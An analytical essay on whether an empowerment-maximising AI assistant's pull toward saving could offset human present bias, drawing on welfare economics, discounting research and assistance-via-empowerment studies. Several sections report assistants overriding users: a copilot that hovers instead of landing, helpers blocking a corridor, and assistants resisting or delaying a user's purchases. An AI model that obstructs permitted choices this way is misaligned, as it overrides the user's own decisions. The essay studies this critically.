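# Can an AI assistant's bias toward accumulation offset human present bias? The second-best argument

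## The argument and the ideas it rests on

People tend to give the present too much weight, and some proposed AI assistants would give too much weight to keeping things for later. According to the second-best argument, these two errors may partly cancel, leaving the user better off than she would be with an assistant without that bias. Suppose a user planned a month ago to save a $3,000 bonus, but when it arrives she asks her assistant to book a holiday with it. The assistant, built to keep her options open, suggests leaving the money in her account. It does so for a poor reason, because it overrates whatever the money could still buy. But she overrates the holiday because it is near, and the assistant's suggestion may push her back toward her earlier plan.

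No published paper seems to state the whole argument. Its parts come from welfare economics, behavioural economics, research on assistants that try to increase what a user can do, and one debate on an internet forum. The oldest part is welfare economics, which supplies the argument's name and logic.

### The theory of the second best

Economists describe an ideal outcome by a list of conditions, for instance that every price equals the cost of making one more unit. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in *The General Theory of Second Best* that when one condition fails and nobody can restore it, meeting all the others need not help and may do harm. They denied that meeting more of the conditions, though not all, "is necessarily, or is even likely to be, superior" to meeting fewer. Besharov takes that sentence as his starting point in *Second-best considerations in correcting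 cognitive biases*.

Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, traces the paper to a conversation between Lipsey and Lancaster at the London School of Economics. In his proof, Lancaster derived the ordinary conditions for an optimum, then added a constraint that blocks one of them and solved the problem again. The constraint generally changes the best values for everything else too. Lancaster's example was an economy with a competitive sector, a monopoly that nobody can change, and a second monopoly under regulation. Under the textbook rule, the regulator would set price equal to marginal cost, but with the other monopoly in place, the best regulated price is generally above marginal cost.

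A hypothetical polluting monopolist illustrates the same point with numbers. Buyers will take Q units at a price of 100 − Q. Each unit costs 20 to make and does 30 of damage to people downwind. The best output is 50 units, because the last unit is then worth 50 to its buyer, which equals its full cost including the damage. A competitive industry ignores the damage and makes 80. A monopolist restricts output to 40 to keep its price up. The combined net benefit to buyers, producer, neighbours and treasury is as follows.

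| Policy | Output | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| End the monopoly and tax the pollution | 50 | 1,250 |
| Leave both alone | 40 | 1,200 |
| Keep the monopoly, tax the pollution at 30 a unit | 25 | 937.5 |
| End the monopoly, leave the pollution untaxed | 80 | 800 |

Correcting either fault alone is worse than correcting neither, but this depends on how large the faults are. If each unit did 40 of damage, the monopolist's output would be exactly right. If each unit did less than 20, ending the monopoly would help even if the pollution stayed untaxed.

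Real industries raise the same problem. James Buchanan argued in 1969 that a tax equal to the full damage suits only competitive industries, and Oates and Strassmann answered in 1984 that the gains from such a tax would probably far exceed the losses from market power. Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2016), in *Market-based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, quantified the problem for American cement, a highly concentrated industry. According to a summary of their study, Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*, when a ton of carbon does $45 of damage, the best carbon tax is only $15 in inland markets. On the coast it is $5, because untaxed foreign plants also take over some of the production. Buchanan's worry was therefore justified for this industry, though establishing that took a detailed model.

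An offsetting distortion can help even if it isn't exactly the right size. In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, Lipsey (2012) models three equally important goods, one of which carries a 10 percent tax that nobody can remove. The best tax on a second good is 4.6 percent, but any tax on it up to 9.6 percent is better than none. If the fixed tax is 100 percent, the best offsetting tax is about 26 percent, and any up to 61 percent is better than none. In this model, at least, an offset can be about twice its ideal size before it does net harm.

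The theorem implies only that one error can offset another, not that it usually does. Lawson (2022), in *The Epistemology of Second Best*, describes a smooth pond churned up by four jackhammers. Switching one off or adding a fifth may calm the water or make it rougher, depending on how the waves interact. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that policymakers who don't know how errors interact should follow the ideal rule wherever they can, because departing from it blindly loses more on average than it gains. Lipsey replies that the same reasoning favours keeping whatever policy is already in place, and that under more realistic assumptions ignorance favours no policy in particular. If he is right, neither leaving the assistant's bias alone nor removing it is the correct default.

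Besharov extends the theorem from markets to the biases of a single person. In his opening example, talking a friend out of being too confident of success may backfire if the confidence was offsetting the friend's other biases. He also cites the economist Matthew Rabin's suggestion that people may overestimate how much they will need in retirement, and that this mistake may offset their tendency to save too little. In the second-best argument for assistants, one of the two offsetting errors is the assistant's rather than the person's.

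### Present bias

Present bias means giving extra weight to costs and benefits that fall now, compared with all later ones. The standard model is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, trace to work of the 1960s and to David Laibson's dissertation of 1994. Write u₀ for how good things are for the person now, u₁ for the next period, and so on. She then values the whole course of events at

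u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here δ measures ordinary patience, and each period of delay multiplies the weight she gives the future by δ. The weight on everything later than now is also multiplied once by β. When β = 1 she has no present bias, and the smaller β is, the more she has.

O'Donoghue and Rabin use simple arithmetic to argue that steady discounting, δ, can't explain short-run impatience on its own. Suppose someone cares just 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow. If that came from steady discounting, it would compound over 365 days to a factor of 0.026, and he would care almost 40 times as much about now as about a year from now, which nobody does. Noticeable impatience over a day or a week therefore suggests that people give extra weight to the present.

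Present bias makes preferences reverse as a date comes near. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) illustrates this with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. Virtually everyone asked on February 1 chooses the seven hours, but when April 1 arrives, most people put the work off. The model reproduces this reversal with, for example, β = 0.8 and δ = 1. In February both dates are in the future, so the person compares 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 with 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 and picks the earlier date. On April 1 the seven hours count in full while the eight still count as 6.4, so she waits. Any β below 7/8 gives the same reversal.

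The same reasoning applies to the bonus, except that she is timing pleasures instead of chores. Suppose the holiday is worth 10 to her if she takes it now, and the money, if saved, will buy something worth 12 next year. A month before payday, she compares 8 with 9.6 and plans to save. On payday, she compares 10 with 9.6 and books the holiday. The model applies to the timing of enjoyment and effort. O'Donoghue and Rabin stress this in their 2015 paper because newcomers tend to apply the model to the timing of payments. The holiday costs her whatever she will later go without, whether she pays today or by credit card in March.

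People also differ in whether they foresee the reversal. Sophisticated people expect their own future present bias, while naive people do not. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, illustrate the difference with a project that takes 1 unit of effort now and 4 in the next period, and then yields a reward of 7. With β = 1/2, a naive person values the total effort at 1 + 2 = 3 and the reward at 3.5, so she starts. One period later, the remaining 4 units are due immediately but the reward still counts as only 3.5, so she quits, and her first unit of effort is wasted. A sophisticated person with the same β would foresee that she would quit, and would not start unless she could bind herself to finish. Economists call such an arrangement a commitment device. It removes or penalises a person's own later options so that she keeps to a plan.

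Most people probably fall somewhere between these extremes. O'Donoghue and Rabin report that models with at least some naivety seem to explain behaviour better, but that there is little clean data on how naive people are. The distinction matters for the assistant because a sophisticated user might welcome one that holds back her money, whereas a naive user sees no need for this and will probably find it obstructive. But a choice that limits later consumption isn't always evidence of sophistication. Someone who keeps buying snacks in small, expensive packets may be rationing herself, or may simply believe each time that she won't want more. Many people hold savings that are hard to withdraw, but these savings also tend to pay a premium, which would attract a naive person too.

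### Whether the earlier self should decide

To call the holiday a mistake, we still need a measure of what is best for her. The usual measure in this literature is the long-run standard, which is the choice she would make with β = 1. It keeps δ unchanged, so impatience does not by itself count as a mistake. If the money would buy something worth only 9 next year, booking the trip would be the right choice by this standard.

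O'Donoghue and Rabin have long argued for this standard, while granting that economists have agreed on none. The main objection is that there is no clear reason to give the earlier self's view more weight. The woman who planned to save is the same person who later wants the holiday, and it is her later self who has to stay at home. Besharov, who adopts the standard for his own model, calls it "arbitrary" to claim that her preferences at one time represent her interests better than those at another. The usual reply, which he also gives, is that people would choose this standard if asked in advance, because someone who could commit herself well before having to make the sacrifice would choose as if she had no present bias.

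The reply is decent, but it shows only that her long-run view is stable. She gives the same answer whether she is asked one month ahead or six, and changes it only on the day. This does not show that the long-run view is wiser. Distance may help her recognize a temptation, or it may make her underrate a pleasure she cannot yet feel.

The argument can rely less on the long-run standard. Early work in the field used a more cautious test, which calls one course better than another only if the person prefers it at every date. This test gives no verdict on a single bonus, because her preference flips on payday, but it can give one on a series of bonuses. Suppose that two arrive a year apart, each worth 10 if she spends it at once or 12 a year later, again with β = 0.8 and δ = 1. On the first payday, spending both is worth 10 + 8 = 18 to her, and keeping both is worth 0.8 × (12 + 12) = 19.2. So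 even then she prefers a rule of keeping to a rule of spending, as she does at every other date. (On the first payday she would most like to spend this bonus and keep the next one, at 19.6, which is how the problem starts.) O'Donoghue and Rabin say that the cautious test and the long-run standard frequently agree, and repeated choices are one way this happens. An assistant that handles one purchase after another is more like a rule than a single refusal. The argument therefore needs the disputed standard less than the example of a single holiday suggests, although a reader who rejects the standard outright will still find many one-off choices in which there is no error to offset.

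### The premises

An option-preserving assistant is designed to keep as many of the user's options open as possible, instead of working out what she wants. Because unspent money can still be used for many things, such an assistant tends to favour saving over spending. This tendency is the assistant's "accumulation pull" in the rest of the argument.

The argument then runs:

1. People underweight the future, by the long-run standard.
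2. The assistant overweights it.
3. Nobody can simply remove either distortion.
4. The two distortions act on the same choices, in opposite directions.
5. Their sizes are close enough that the user ends up nearer to the long-run standard with the assistant's pull than without it.

If all five premises hold, an engineer who removes the assistant's pull toward accumulation and changes nothing else makes the user worse off, much as the regulator does harm by taxing the polluting monopolist. The dispute is over premises 3, 4 and 5.

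The comparison with the monopolist looks weakest at premise 3. Second-best reasoning starts from a fault that nobody can repair, but designers write the assistant's objective. If they can remove the pull and also help the user with her present bias directly, they don't need two errors that cancel. Premise 4 fits the bonus, which the user is tempted to spend. It fits the April work much less well, because there she is tempted to wait, and an assistant that favours keeping options open may well encourage waiting. Premise 5 has to be checked by measurement, as it did for cement. If the pull is too strong, the user saves or waits more than the long-run standard recommends, and a large enough overcorrection leaves her worse off than her present bias alone would.

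## How an option-preserving assistant comes to favour accumulation

The argument's second premise is that the assistant overweights the future. This tendency is an unintended side effect of a measure that researchers adopted for a different problem, helping a person without knowing what she wants. The idea is that if she keeps as many options as possible, whatever she wants is probably among them.

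### Counting what a person could still do

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005 and named it empowerment. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"), write the empowerment of a person in state s as

E(s) = max I(A; S | s)

Here A is the sequence of actions she takes over the next T steps, and S is the state of the world after them. I is their mutual information, the number of bits an observer learns about one by finding out the other. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing her actions at random. Engineers call this maximum channel capacity when they work out how much information a telephone line can carry. Here the world takes the place of the line, and her empowerment is high if different actions would lead to clearly different states of the world.

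The formula becomes much simpler when each action has only one possible result. Mutual information is the uncertainty about S minus the uncertainty that remains once we know A. Here none remains, so mutual information equals the uncertainty about S. That uncertainty is largest when all the outcomes she can reach are equally likely, so her empowerment is log₂ N, where N is the number of those outcomes.

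For example, a shopper has ten coins in a shop that sells apples and buns for one coin each. She can leave with any combination of up to ten items, including none.

| Coins left | Combinations she can still reach | Empowerment (bits) | Cost of spending one more coin (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 6.04 | 0.26 |
| 9 | 55 | 5.78 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 21 | 4.39 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | – |

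Buying an apple rules out the 11 combinations that contain no apple and adds none. Every later purchase also only removes combinations, so an assistant that maximizes her empowerment treats each one as a loss. With n coins left, spending one reduces her empowerment by log₂(1 + 2/n) bits, so spending the last of ten coins reduces it about six times as much as spending the first.

How much a purchase reduces her options therefore depends heavily on what else she owns. Suppose each good costs $100 and the holiday takes the whole $3,000 bonus. If the bonus is all her money, booking the trip reduces her options by 8.95 bits. If she has another $30,000 in savings, it reduces them by 0.27 bits. Neither figure depends on how much she would enjoy the trip or how strongly she favours the present.

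Saving can also increase the number of combinations the user can buy. If ten coins grow to eleven over a year, the number rises from 66 to 78. Some spending increases it too. If one coin buys a bus ticket to a second shop with two more goods, also at one coin each, the other nine coins can buy 715 combinations, so the assistant will recommend the ticket. The bias toward accumulation therefore works against spending that uses up options, such as a dinner or a holiday, and favours spending that creates them, such as a training course.

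Designers often have the assistant add up the user's options over all future steps, which also makes it favour delay. A purchase she will eventually make then scores higher the later she makes it, because she still has all ten coins on each day she waits.

### Hovering landers and blocked corridors

This did not look like a problem in the first experiments, because the simulated people in them were stuck. Du and colleagues placed a simulated person on a grid, boxed in by four blocks too heavy for her to move, and trained an assistant to move the blocks. An assistant that inferred her goal from two candidates, one of them correct, freed her in all 100 trials. When it had to consider every cell of the grid as a possible goal, it succeeded in only half the trials and sometimes put a block on the cell she was trying to reach. An assistant that maximized her empowerment succeeded every time without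 a list of goals, but took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 for the assistant with two candidate goals.

The same team then recruited 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to set a craft down between two flags. A software copilot could override the player but could not see where the flags were. In training it earned a reward for landings plus a bonus based on an easily computed proxy for empowerment. To calculate the proxy, the program simulated ten random continuations from each state and measured how widely the craft's final positions varied. Each person flew 50 rounds with this copilot and 50 with one trained without the bonus. They landed successfully 33 percent of the time with the bonus and 17 percent without it.

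That result depended on a small weight for the bonus, 0.001, which the team had picked after trying values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots. Larger weights made the copilot concentrate on keeping the craft steady, and when the weight was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Hovering resembles refusing to spend because it keeps many landing places available. Landing uses up those options, even though it is the purpose of the flight.

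Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) found a related failure in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*. Their helper maximizes the number of states another agent, the leader, can reach within a set number of steps. One version of this count equals empowerment if actions have deterministic results and the leader's own behaviour replaces the maximum in the formula. In one test, the leader wanted an apple at the end of a dead-end corridor and could get it without help. A helper that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because the leader could reach few places from inside the corridor. Helpers that looked further ahead and gave enough weight to later steps stayed out of the way. When Franzmeyer and colleagues ran Du and colleagues' method on the same grid, it left the corridor open with a horizon of one step but blocked it with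 horizons of three and twelve, possibly because its stand-in for empowerment also counts some of the helper's own options.

A longer horizon solves the problem in the corridor, but probably not with money. It presumably works in the corridor because a leader with twelve steps can walk in and out again, so going in no longer rules out many options. A shopper who has taken a holiday can't get the money back, however long the horizon, and a longer horizon only adds more future days on which not having it counts.

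The formula above takes the maximum over everything the person might do. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead measure how much her present action affects a randomly chosen later state, given how she and the assistant actually behave. They call the discounted sum of this quantity over time "effective empowerment". They tested their method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a program trained to imitate people as the cook. In a cramped kitchen, the average score was 91 with the new assistant, 69 with one that acted at random and 5 with one that used the 2020 method.

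Myers and colleagues also prove that, for a sufficiently patient assistant, effective empowerment puts a lower bound on how well the person does on average. The proof assumes that her possible goals are spread evenly over all the states of the world. This helps explain why the approach can work well and still fail at the moment of purchase. Keeping options open is good for the average of all the goals she might have, but on payday she has one particular goal. In the paper's own example of the danger, an assistant that counts options might discourage a couple from having a child because parents can travel to far fewer places on holiday.

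### The objection that she never gets to spend

Jacob Cannell (2022) addressed money directly in an internet forum post, *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. He argued that a safe AI would not need a detailed model of human values, because wealth, health, knowledge and influence help with almost any long-term goal. The AI could give people more of these and let them choose their own goals.

Charlie Steiner replied that an AI of this kind would not care what he wanted to do with his power. It would even oppose his plans, "because I might spend my power on them". Ideally for the AI, he would stop wanting anything except power. Steiner compared people's values to rivers that run into one ocean. He objected that so many rivers lead there, and that nobody can tell which river the water came from once it arrives.

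Steven Byrnes took up the objection and added a test with two cases. In the good case, the AI spends Monday gathering resources and hands them over on Tuesday for the person to use as he likes. In the bad case, the AI spends Monday making him hungrier for power, so that from Tuesday on he gathers more resources himself. The person ends up with more resources in both cases, and Byrnes could not see how the formula would distinguish between them.

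Cannell conceded the central point, writing that "long-termism favors saving/investing over spending", but suggested ways to limit the problem. One could tune the AI's discount rate to the user's, or rely on learned human values for the short term and on empowerment only for the long term. However, values learned from what she does on payday would presumably include her present bias. Cannell also argued that much apparent spending converts money into other assets. An evening out with friends turns it into social standing, and a trip in a submarine turns it into knowledge and a good story. He saw the true conflicts in private pleasures, such as an expensive meal eaten alone at home.

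The conversion reply narrows the objection, since counting only money misses what a purchase adds to the buyer's other resources. But it defends the evening with friends for the wrong reason. An AI that approves of dinner because it builds influence will prefer a duller dinner with more useful people. Steiner made a similar point, saying that we want such things for other reasons and only afterwards notice that they are empowering.

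Another commenter brought up the hovering copilot. Cannell answered that the game is too short to be a fair test, because on a longer mission a craft with limited fuel would have to land to survive. That seems right for landers, since hovering burns fuel and eventually reduces the craft's options. But money in an account that pays interest grows, so waiting can keep adding options for as long as the user lives. The commenter had seen this difficulty, and wrote that the AI is short-sighted if its horizon is too short and never lets you spend your money if its horizon is too long.

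In his most general defence, Cannell argued that as the discount factor approaches 1, a plan that maximizes power becomes the same as a plan that maximizes whatever the person truly values, for a wide range of values. In a standard model of saving, a person whose enjoyment rises with the logarithm of her spending, and who discounts each year by a factor of δ, does best to spend a share 1 − δ of her wealth every year. That share is 5 percent when δ = 0.95 and 0.1 percent when δ = 0.999, and it approaches zero as δ approaches 1. So the two plans do converge in this model, but only because the person has almost stopped spending. The long-run standard uses her own δ, so a user with δ = 0.95 who follows her assistant's advice to spend almost nothing is making a mistake by that standard too.

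### Power as the ability to reach goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity has no clear connection with reaching goals. They build a replacement in steps, beginning with one possible goal, such as owning a bicycle. The person's "goal-attainment capability" C for that goal is 1 if she has already reached it. Otherwise it is γₕ times the value of C that the AI expects one step later. The human discount parameter γₕ lies between 0 and 1, so a goal she is certain to reach in three steps counts γₕ³. The expectation takes account of how she would act if she had this goal, and also of how the AI will act. Her power is then

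I = log₂ (sum of C^ζ over all the goals she might have)

Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. One goal she is certain to reach then counts more than two goals she can each reach with probability 1/2. If she is certain to reach whichever of k goals she chooses, her power is log₂ k, as in the count of apples and buns.

Unlike that count, the measure depends on how the AI will act. Suppose the shopper has one coin and could buy any of three things with it by the next step. Heitzig and Potham require every state to satisfy some possible goal, so holding the coin counts as one. If the AI will let her buy, then while she holds the coin her power is log₂(1 + 3γₕ²), or 1.78 bits when γₕ = 0.9. After a purchase it is 0, since she has reached one goal and lost the others, so this measure also favours keeping the coin. But if the AI never lets her buy anything, the three purchases are out of reach even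 while she holds the coin, so her power is again 0 and the permanent refusal gains nothing. The effective empowerment of Myers and colleagues should behave similarly, since it also depends on what the assistant does. The objection that she never gets to spend is therefore too strong against these measures, though the assistant still has a reason to delay.

Heitzig and Potham calculate how long the AI would delay in one simple case. A person wants the AI to do either A or B, the act is irreversible, and she gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. The AI can commit in advance to obeying after a fixed number of matching answers. With γₕ = 0.99, its best rule is to ask for confirmation once and then obey. If we put γₕ = 0.9 into their formula instead, the best rule is to obey at once. An assistant like this would cause little trouble on payday. However, the result depends on the advance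 commitment. An AI that reconsidered at every step might find the same reason to wait each time, much as the worker on April 1 does. Heitzig and Potham also say that in this case an AI maximizing a discounted channel capacity would obey immediately, so an AI that maximizes the newer measure isn't always less hesitant.

The AI must also weigh her power at different times. For a single user, and with their parameter for uncertainty set to 1, it tries to make the expected value of this sum as small as possible:

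2^(−ηP₀) + γᵣ 2^(−ηP₁) + γᵣ² 2^(−ηP₂) + …

P₀ is her power now (up to a scaling factor), P₁ is her power at the next step, and so on. The robot discount parameter γᵣ sets how much later power counts. The positive smoothing parameter η sets how strongly the AI avoids periods of low power. γᵣ, η and γₕ affect the pull differently.

Lowering γₕ is the clearest way to weaken the effect. In the example with one coin, a purchase loses 1.78 bits when γₕ is 0.9, 0.81 bits at 0.5 and 0.04 bits at 0.1. The loss never quite disappears, but as γₕ falls, the purchases she could make later come to count for very little compared with the one she has made.

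Lowering γᵣ makes the AI less inclined to tie up money for years to have more at the end. But the AI remains reluctant to spend, because a purchase already lowers her power at the next step.

More smoothing weakens the bias toward accumulation in one way and strengthens it in another. With η = 1 and almost no discounting, the AI prefers 4 bits of power in each of two years to 3 bits followed by 9, so it won't keep her poor now to make her rich later. But the sum penalizes near-empty accounts very heavily. If we use the count of apples and buns as her power, spending the last coin raises the sum 220 times as much as spending the first of ten, compared with six times when we measured the loss in bits, so a user with little money would feel a stronger pull toward saving than before.

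There is also a limit on how many options are worth having. An AI that maximized channel capacity would offer as many as it could. In Heitzig and Potham's model people make more mistakes as the menu grows, and the best number of options is roughly (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1), where b measures how reliably the person picks what she wants. With b = 3 and ζ = 2 that is about 19. If we apply this to the shopper and treat every combination as a separate option, she has slightly more power with nine coins (2.02 bits) than with ten (1.88 bits), and the pull on the first coin reverses. This is a weaker check on accumulation than it looks, though. The AI could keep all ten coins for her and show her a shortlist. (A shortlist might also spare her temptations, which their model leaves out.)

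Finally, the designer can choose how strictly the AI maximizes. In Heitzig and Potham's design, it picks actions at random, and a parameter βᵣ sets how strongly the odds favour better ones. Suppose it looks one step ahead and compares keeping a coin with spending it. With βᵣ = 1, it favours keeping by 66 to 55 when the shopper has ten coins and by 3 to 1 when she has one. With βᵣ = 10, those odds rise to about 6 to 1 and 59,000 to 1, respectively. A low βᵣ weakens the bias toward keeping coins everywhere, but it also makes everything useful the assistant does less reliable.

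Heitzig and Potham also mention letting the AI learn which goals the person actually has and weighting the sum accordingly. Options she would never use would then stop counting, which might remove most of the pull toward accumulation. But the assistant would again have to infer what she wants, which is the task that empowerment was meant to avoid.

Premise 2 therefore depends heavily on the designer's choices. Depending on the parameters, the assistant might ask a single question before it books the holiday, or it might almost always resist the purchase. Heitzig and Potham's results are theoretical, and the experiments from 2020 to 2024 involved landers, grids and kitchens. None of this work measures how strongly an assistant would favour accumulation when handling real users' money.

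## How large human present bias is

The two errors can cancel only if they are similar in size, so the argument needs a figure for β. Economists estimate it mainly from experiments in which people divide rewards between dates, and from models fitted to what households own and owe. Their average estimates range from 0.5 to almost 1, where 1 means no present bias. The right figure depends largely on what the person is choosing.

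### How an experiment measures β

Someone who takes $20 today over $22 next month may have present bias, but she may also be impatient in general, or dislike having all her money arrive on one date. Andreoni and Sprenger introduced the convex time budget to tell these apart, in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*. In the original version, as described in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019), a participant divides 100 tokens between a sooner and a later payment date. Tokens are usually worth more on the later date, which amounts to an interest rate. She repeats this many times with different dates and rates.

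Suppose x dollars give her enjoyment in proportion to x^α, with α between 0 and 1, so that each extra dollar on the same date adds less. Write R for the later value of a token divided by its sooner value, and k for the number of periods between the dates. If we leave aside her other income, and the sooner date is today, her best division is

sooner payment / later payment = (βδᵏR)^(1/(α − 1))

The formula includes β only when the sooner date is today. When both dates are in the future, the experimenter can therefore learn α from how strongly the participant's division responds to R, and δ from how it changes with the length of the gap. The experimenter finds β by asking the same question twice, once starting today and once starting later.

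For example, suppose a person has α = 0.5, δ = 1 and β = 0.9, and a token is worth $1 sooner or $1.10 later. She puts 48 tokens on the sooner date when both dates are in the future, and 53 when the sooner date is today. A person without present bias would choose 48 both times, so the estimate of present bias comes entirely from a shift of five tokens. Researchers ask 22 questions on average to estimate the parameters.

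The comparison fails if money today is more certain or less trouble to collect. To address this, Andreoni and Sprenger gave participants a researcher's business card in case a payment went missing. They also paid half of the participation fee on each date, so everyone would receive something both times.

### Money, effort and consumption

Imai and colleagues collected 220 estimates from 28 articles that used this method. Their best guess at the overall average is 0.95. For money alone, the average is 0.98, which they could not distinguish statistically from 1. The average is 0.88 in experiments where people divided tedious work, instead of payments, between dates.

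The figure for effort comes from only 24 estimates in nine studies, and researchers may have been more willing to report low values of β than high ones. If so, imprecise studies should show lower values than precise ones, because an imprecise estimate has to be far below 1 to differ significantly from it. Imai and colleagues found this pattern in the effort studies. One correction, which extrapolates to a study with no sampling error, raises the average to 0.99. Two others put it at 0.90 and 0.93, and Imai and colleagues favour that range.

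In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) ran an experiment on effort and a companion experiment on money. They found very little time inconsistency in choices about money and considerably more in choices about work. Present bias in dividing the work also helped predict who would want a binding commitment device. This gives the long-run standard some support, since it suggests that some participants saw their own present bias as a problem.

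*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) looks beyond token experiments and finds stronger bias. It pools 86 studies and, after correcting for selective reporting, estimates β for money at 0.94 (95 percent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). For other rewards, it estimates β at 0.75 (0.643 to 0.857) and finds no evidence of selective reporting. It also finds that people show less present bias over effort than over rewards such as real consumption. Since the average of 0.75 includes effort, the figure for consumption alone is presumably lower.

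An earlier version of their analysis, *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (2021), suggests possible reasons why the two sets of averages differ. Token experiments tended to give values nearer to 1 than experiments in which people choose from a list of sooner and later payments, although the gap was no longer significant once Cheung and colleagues controlled for other differences between studies. Present bias was also stronger among adults in general than among university students, who supply a large share of the data.

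Studies that use money probably give values of β so close to 1 because people don't have to spend a payment when they receive it. Someone with $500 in her account who is offered $20 today or $22 next month can take the $22 and spend $20 of her own money tonight. However strong her present bias, the larger payment leaves her better off, so her choice reveals little about β. She can't do the same with an hour of tedious work, because the unpleasantness comes when she does the work.

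Another reason is that experimenters often delay the "immediate" payment by a few hours to make it as convenient as the later one. *How Soon is Now?* tested this explanation with 494 people in Kenya, by making same-day payments either straight after the session or at the close of business. Across the money studies that Imai and colleagues compared, β is about 0.04 lower when people get the "immediate" payment before they leave than when they get it later the same day. They also cite a 2018 experiment by Ned Augenblick, in which a delay of a few hours substantially reduced present bias.

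Experimenters also usually carry out only one of a participant's answers, chosen at random, so no single answer is certain to count. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide about 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made when the work was imminent. He found far greater present bias when the consequence was certain as well as immediate. Real purchases, such as a holiday that a user tells her assistant to book, are usually certain, so the experimental averages may understate her bias.

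### What household finances imply

Laibson, Lee and colleagues (2007), in *Estimating Discount Functions with Consumption Choices over the Lifecycle*, infer β from how people manage money over a lifetime. They model households that earn an uncertain income, can hold both cash and assets that are hard to sell, and can borrow on credit cards. They simulate what these households would do at each age under different values of β, δ and risk aversion, then look for the values that best match real households. For each of four age groups, they compare the share of households with card debt, the average card debt, and the average wealth of households with and without card debt. The closest match has β = 0.50 and δ = 0.99.

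The low β and the high δ explain different facts. A household with δ near 1 will build up wealth for retirement, especially in assets it can't easily cash out. But without present bias, a household that patient would seldom pay credit card interest. A low β explains the borrowing and is still consistent with the household building up wealth.

The estimate depends on the model, though. In an earlier version, Tobacman, Laibson and Repetto estimated a discount rate of 40 percent a year in the short term and 4.3 percent in the long term, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.7. The later version uses a different model and matches it to different facts.

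| Source | Kind of choice | Average or best-fitting β |
|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues | Money, token experiments | 0.98 |
| Imai and colleagues | Effort, token experiments | 0.88 |
| Cheung and colleagues | Money, all methods | 0.94 |
| Cheung and colleagues | Other rewards, all methods | 0.75 |
| Tobacman and colleagues | Household wealth, debt and spending | about 0.7 |
| Laibson and colleagues | Household wealth and card debt | 0.50 |

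Some of the gap between the experiments and the household models may come from what the models leave out. If people also run up card debt because they misjudge the interest or forget a bill, a model without those mistakes will count that debt as present bias, and its estimate of β will be too low. The two methods also define the present differently. In an experiment it may be this afternoon, while a life-cycle model typically uses one-year periods, so the estimates may differ even for the same person.

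A user who wants to spend her bonus on a holiday is choosing something to enjoy, so a β somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9 is more plausible for her than the estimates for money. That is a wide range for an assistant to correct for. If she is only deciding when to receive a payment, the estimates for money apply, and an assistant that favours the later date has almost no present bias to offset.

### Hard sums and reasonable doubts

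A measured β below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that a person overweights the present. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2025) examines the "hyperbolic" pattern in choices about money, in which people are very impatient over short delays and much less so over long ones. It argues that the pattern reflects mistakes people make because delayed payments are hard to value. The pattern was strongly associated with inconsistent choices and with people's uncertainty about their own answers, and it grew when the questions became more complicated. It also appeared almost unchanged in tasks that required similar calculations but involved no delay, where present bias can't be the cause.

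Difficulty with arithmetic can look like present bias. Suppose a woman discounts by a steady 1 percent a month, so $100 is worth $99 to her if it comes in a month and $55 if it comes in five years. Because she finds these values hard to work out, her answers shift a fifth of the way toward $50, to $89 and $54. A researcher who fits the standard model to her answers will estimate β = 0.90, although she has no present bias.

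She is still making a mistake, but an assistant would do better to help her with the arithmetic than to push her toward later rewards in general. She undervalues the payment next month by $10 and the payment in five years by only $1, and she overvalues anything more than about six years away. If the assistant increased the weight on all later payments by enough to undo a β of 0.90, it would value next month's payment correctly but value the one in five years at $60 instead of the correct $55.

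Such a user may also be easily persuaded to save too much. Enke and Graeber found in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* that people who worry about getting these choices wrong are twice as likely as others to take an expert's advice to wait. This helps them if the advice is sound, but an assistant that overrates saving would advise waiting whether or not it was right for the user.

How much of the measured present bias complexity explains depends on the method. In an earlier version of *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea reported that ignoring people's responses to complexity "severely inflates" estimates of present bias from fitted models. Token experiments should be less affected because they compare two questions with the same gap between the dates, so an error that depends on the length of the gap should largely cancel. The paper's evidence is also about money.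 People show more present bias when deciding whether to do an hour's dull work today or next week than they do with money, even though the decision about work takes little calculation.

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, explains present bias without assuming that people make a mistake. A later reward may never arrive, and a sensible person discounts it for that risk. She discounts at a steady rate if the risk is constant and she knows it, but if she doesn't know it, she should discount steeply at first and more gently later. Suppose half of all promises have a 1 percent risk of failing each month, the other half have a 30 percent risk, and she can't tell which kind she has. The first month of waiting reduces her chance of getting the reward by 15.5 percent. The thirteenth reduces it by only 1.4 percent, because a promise that has lasted a year is almost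 certainly one of the reliable ones.

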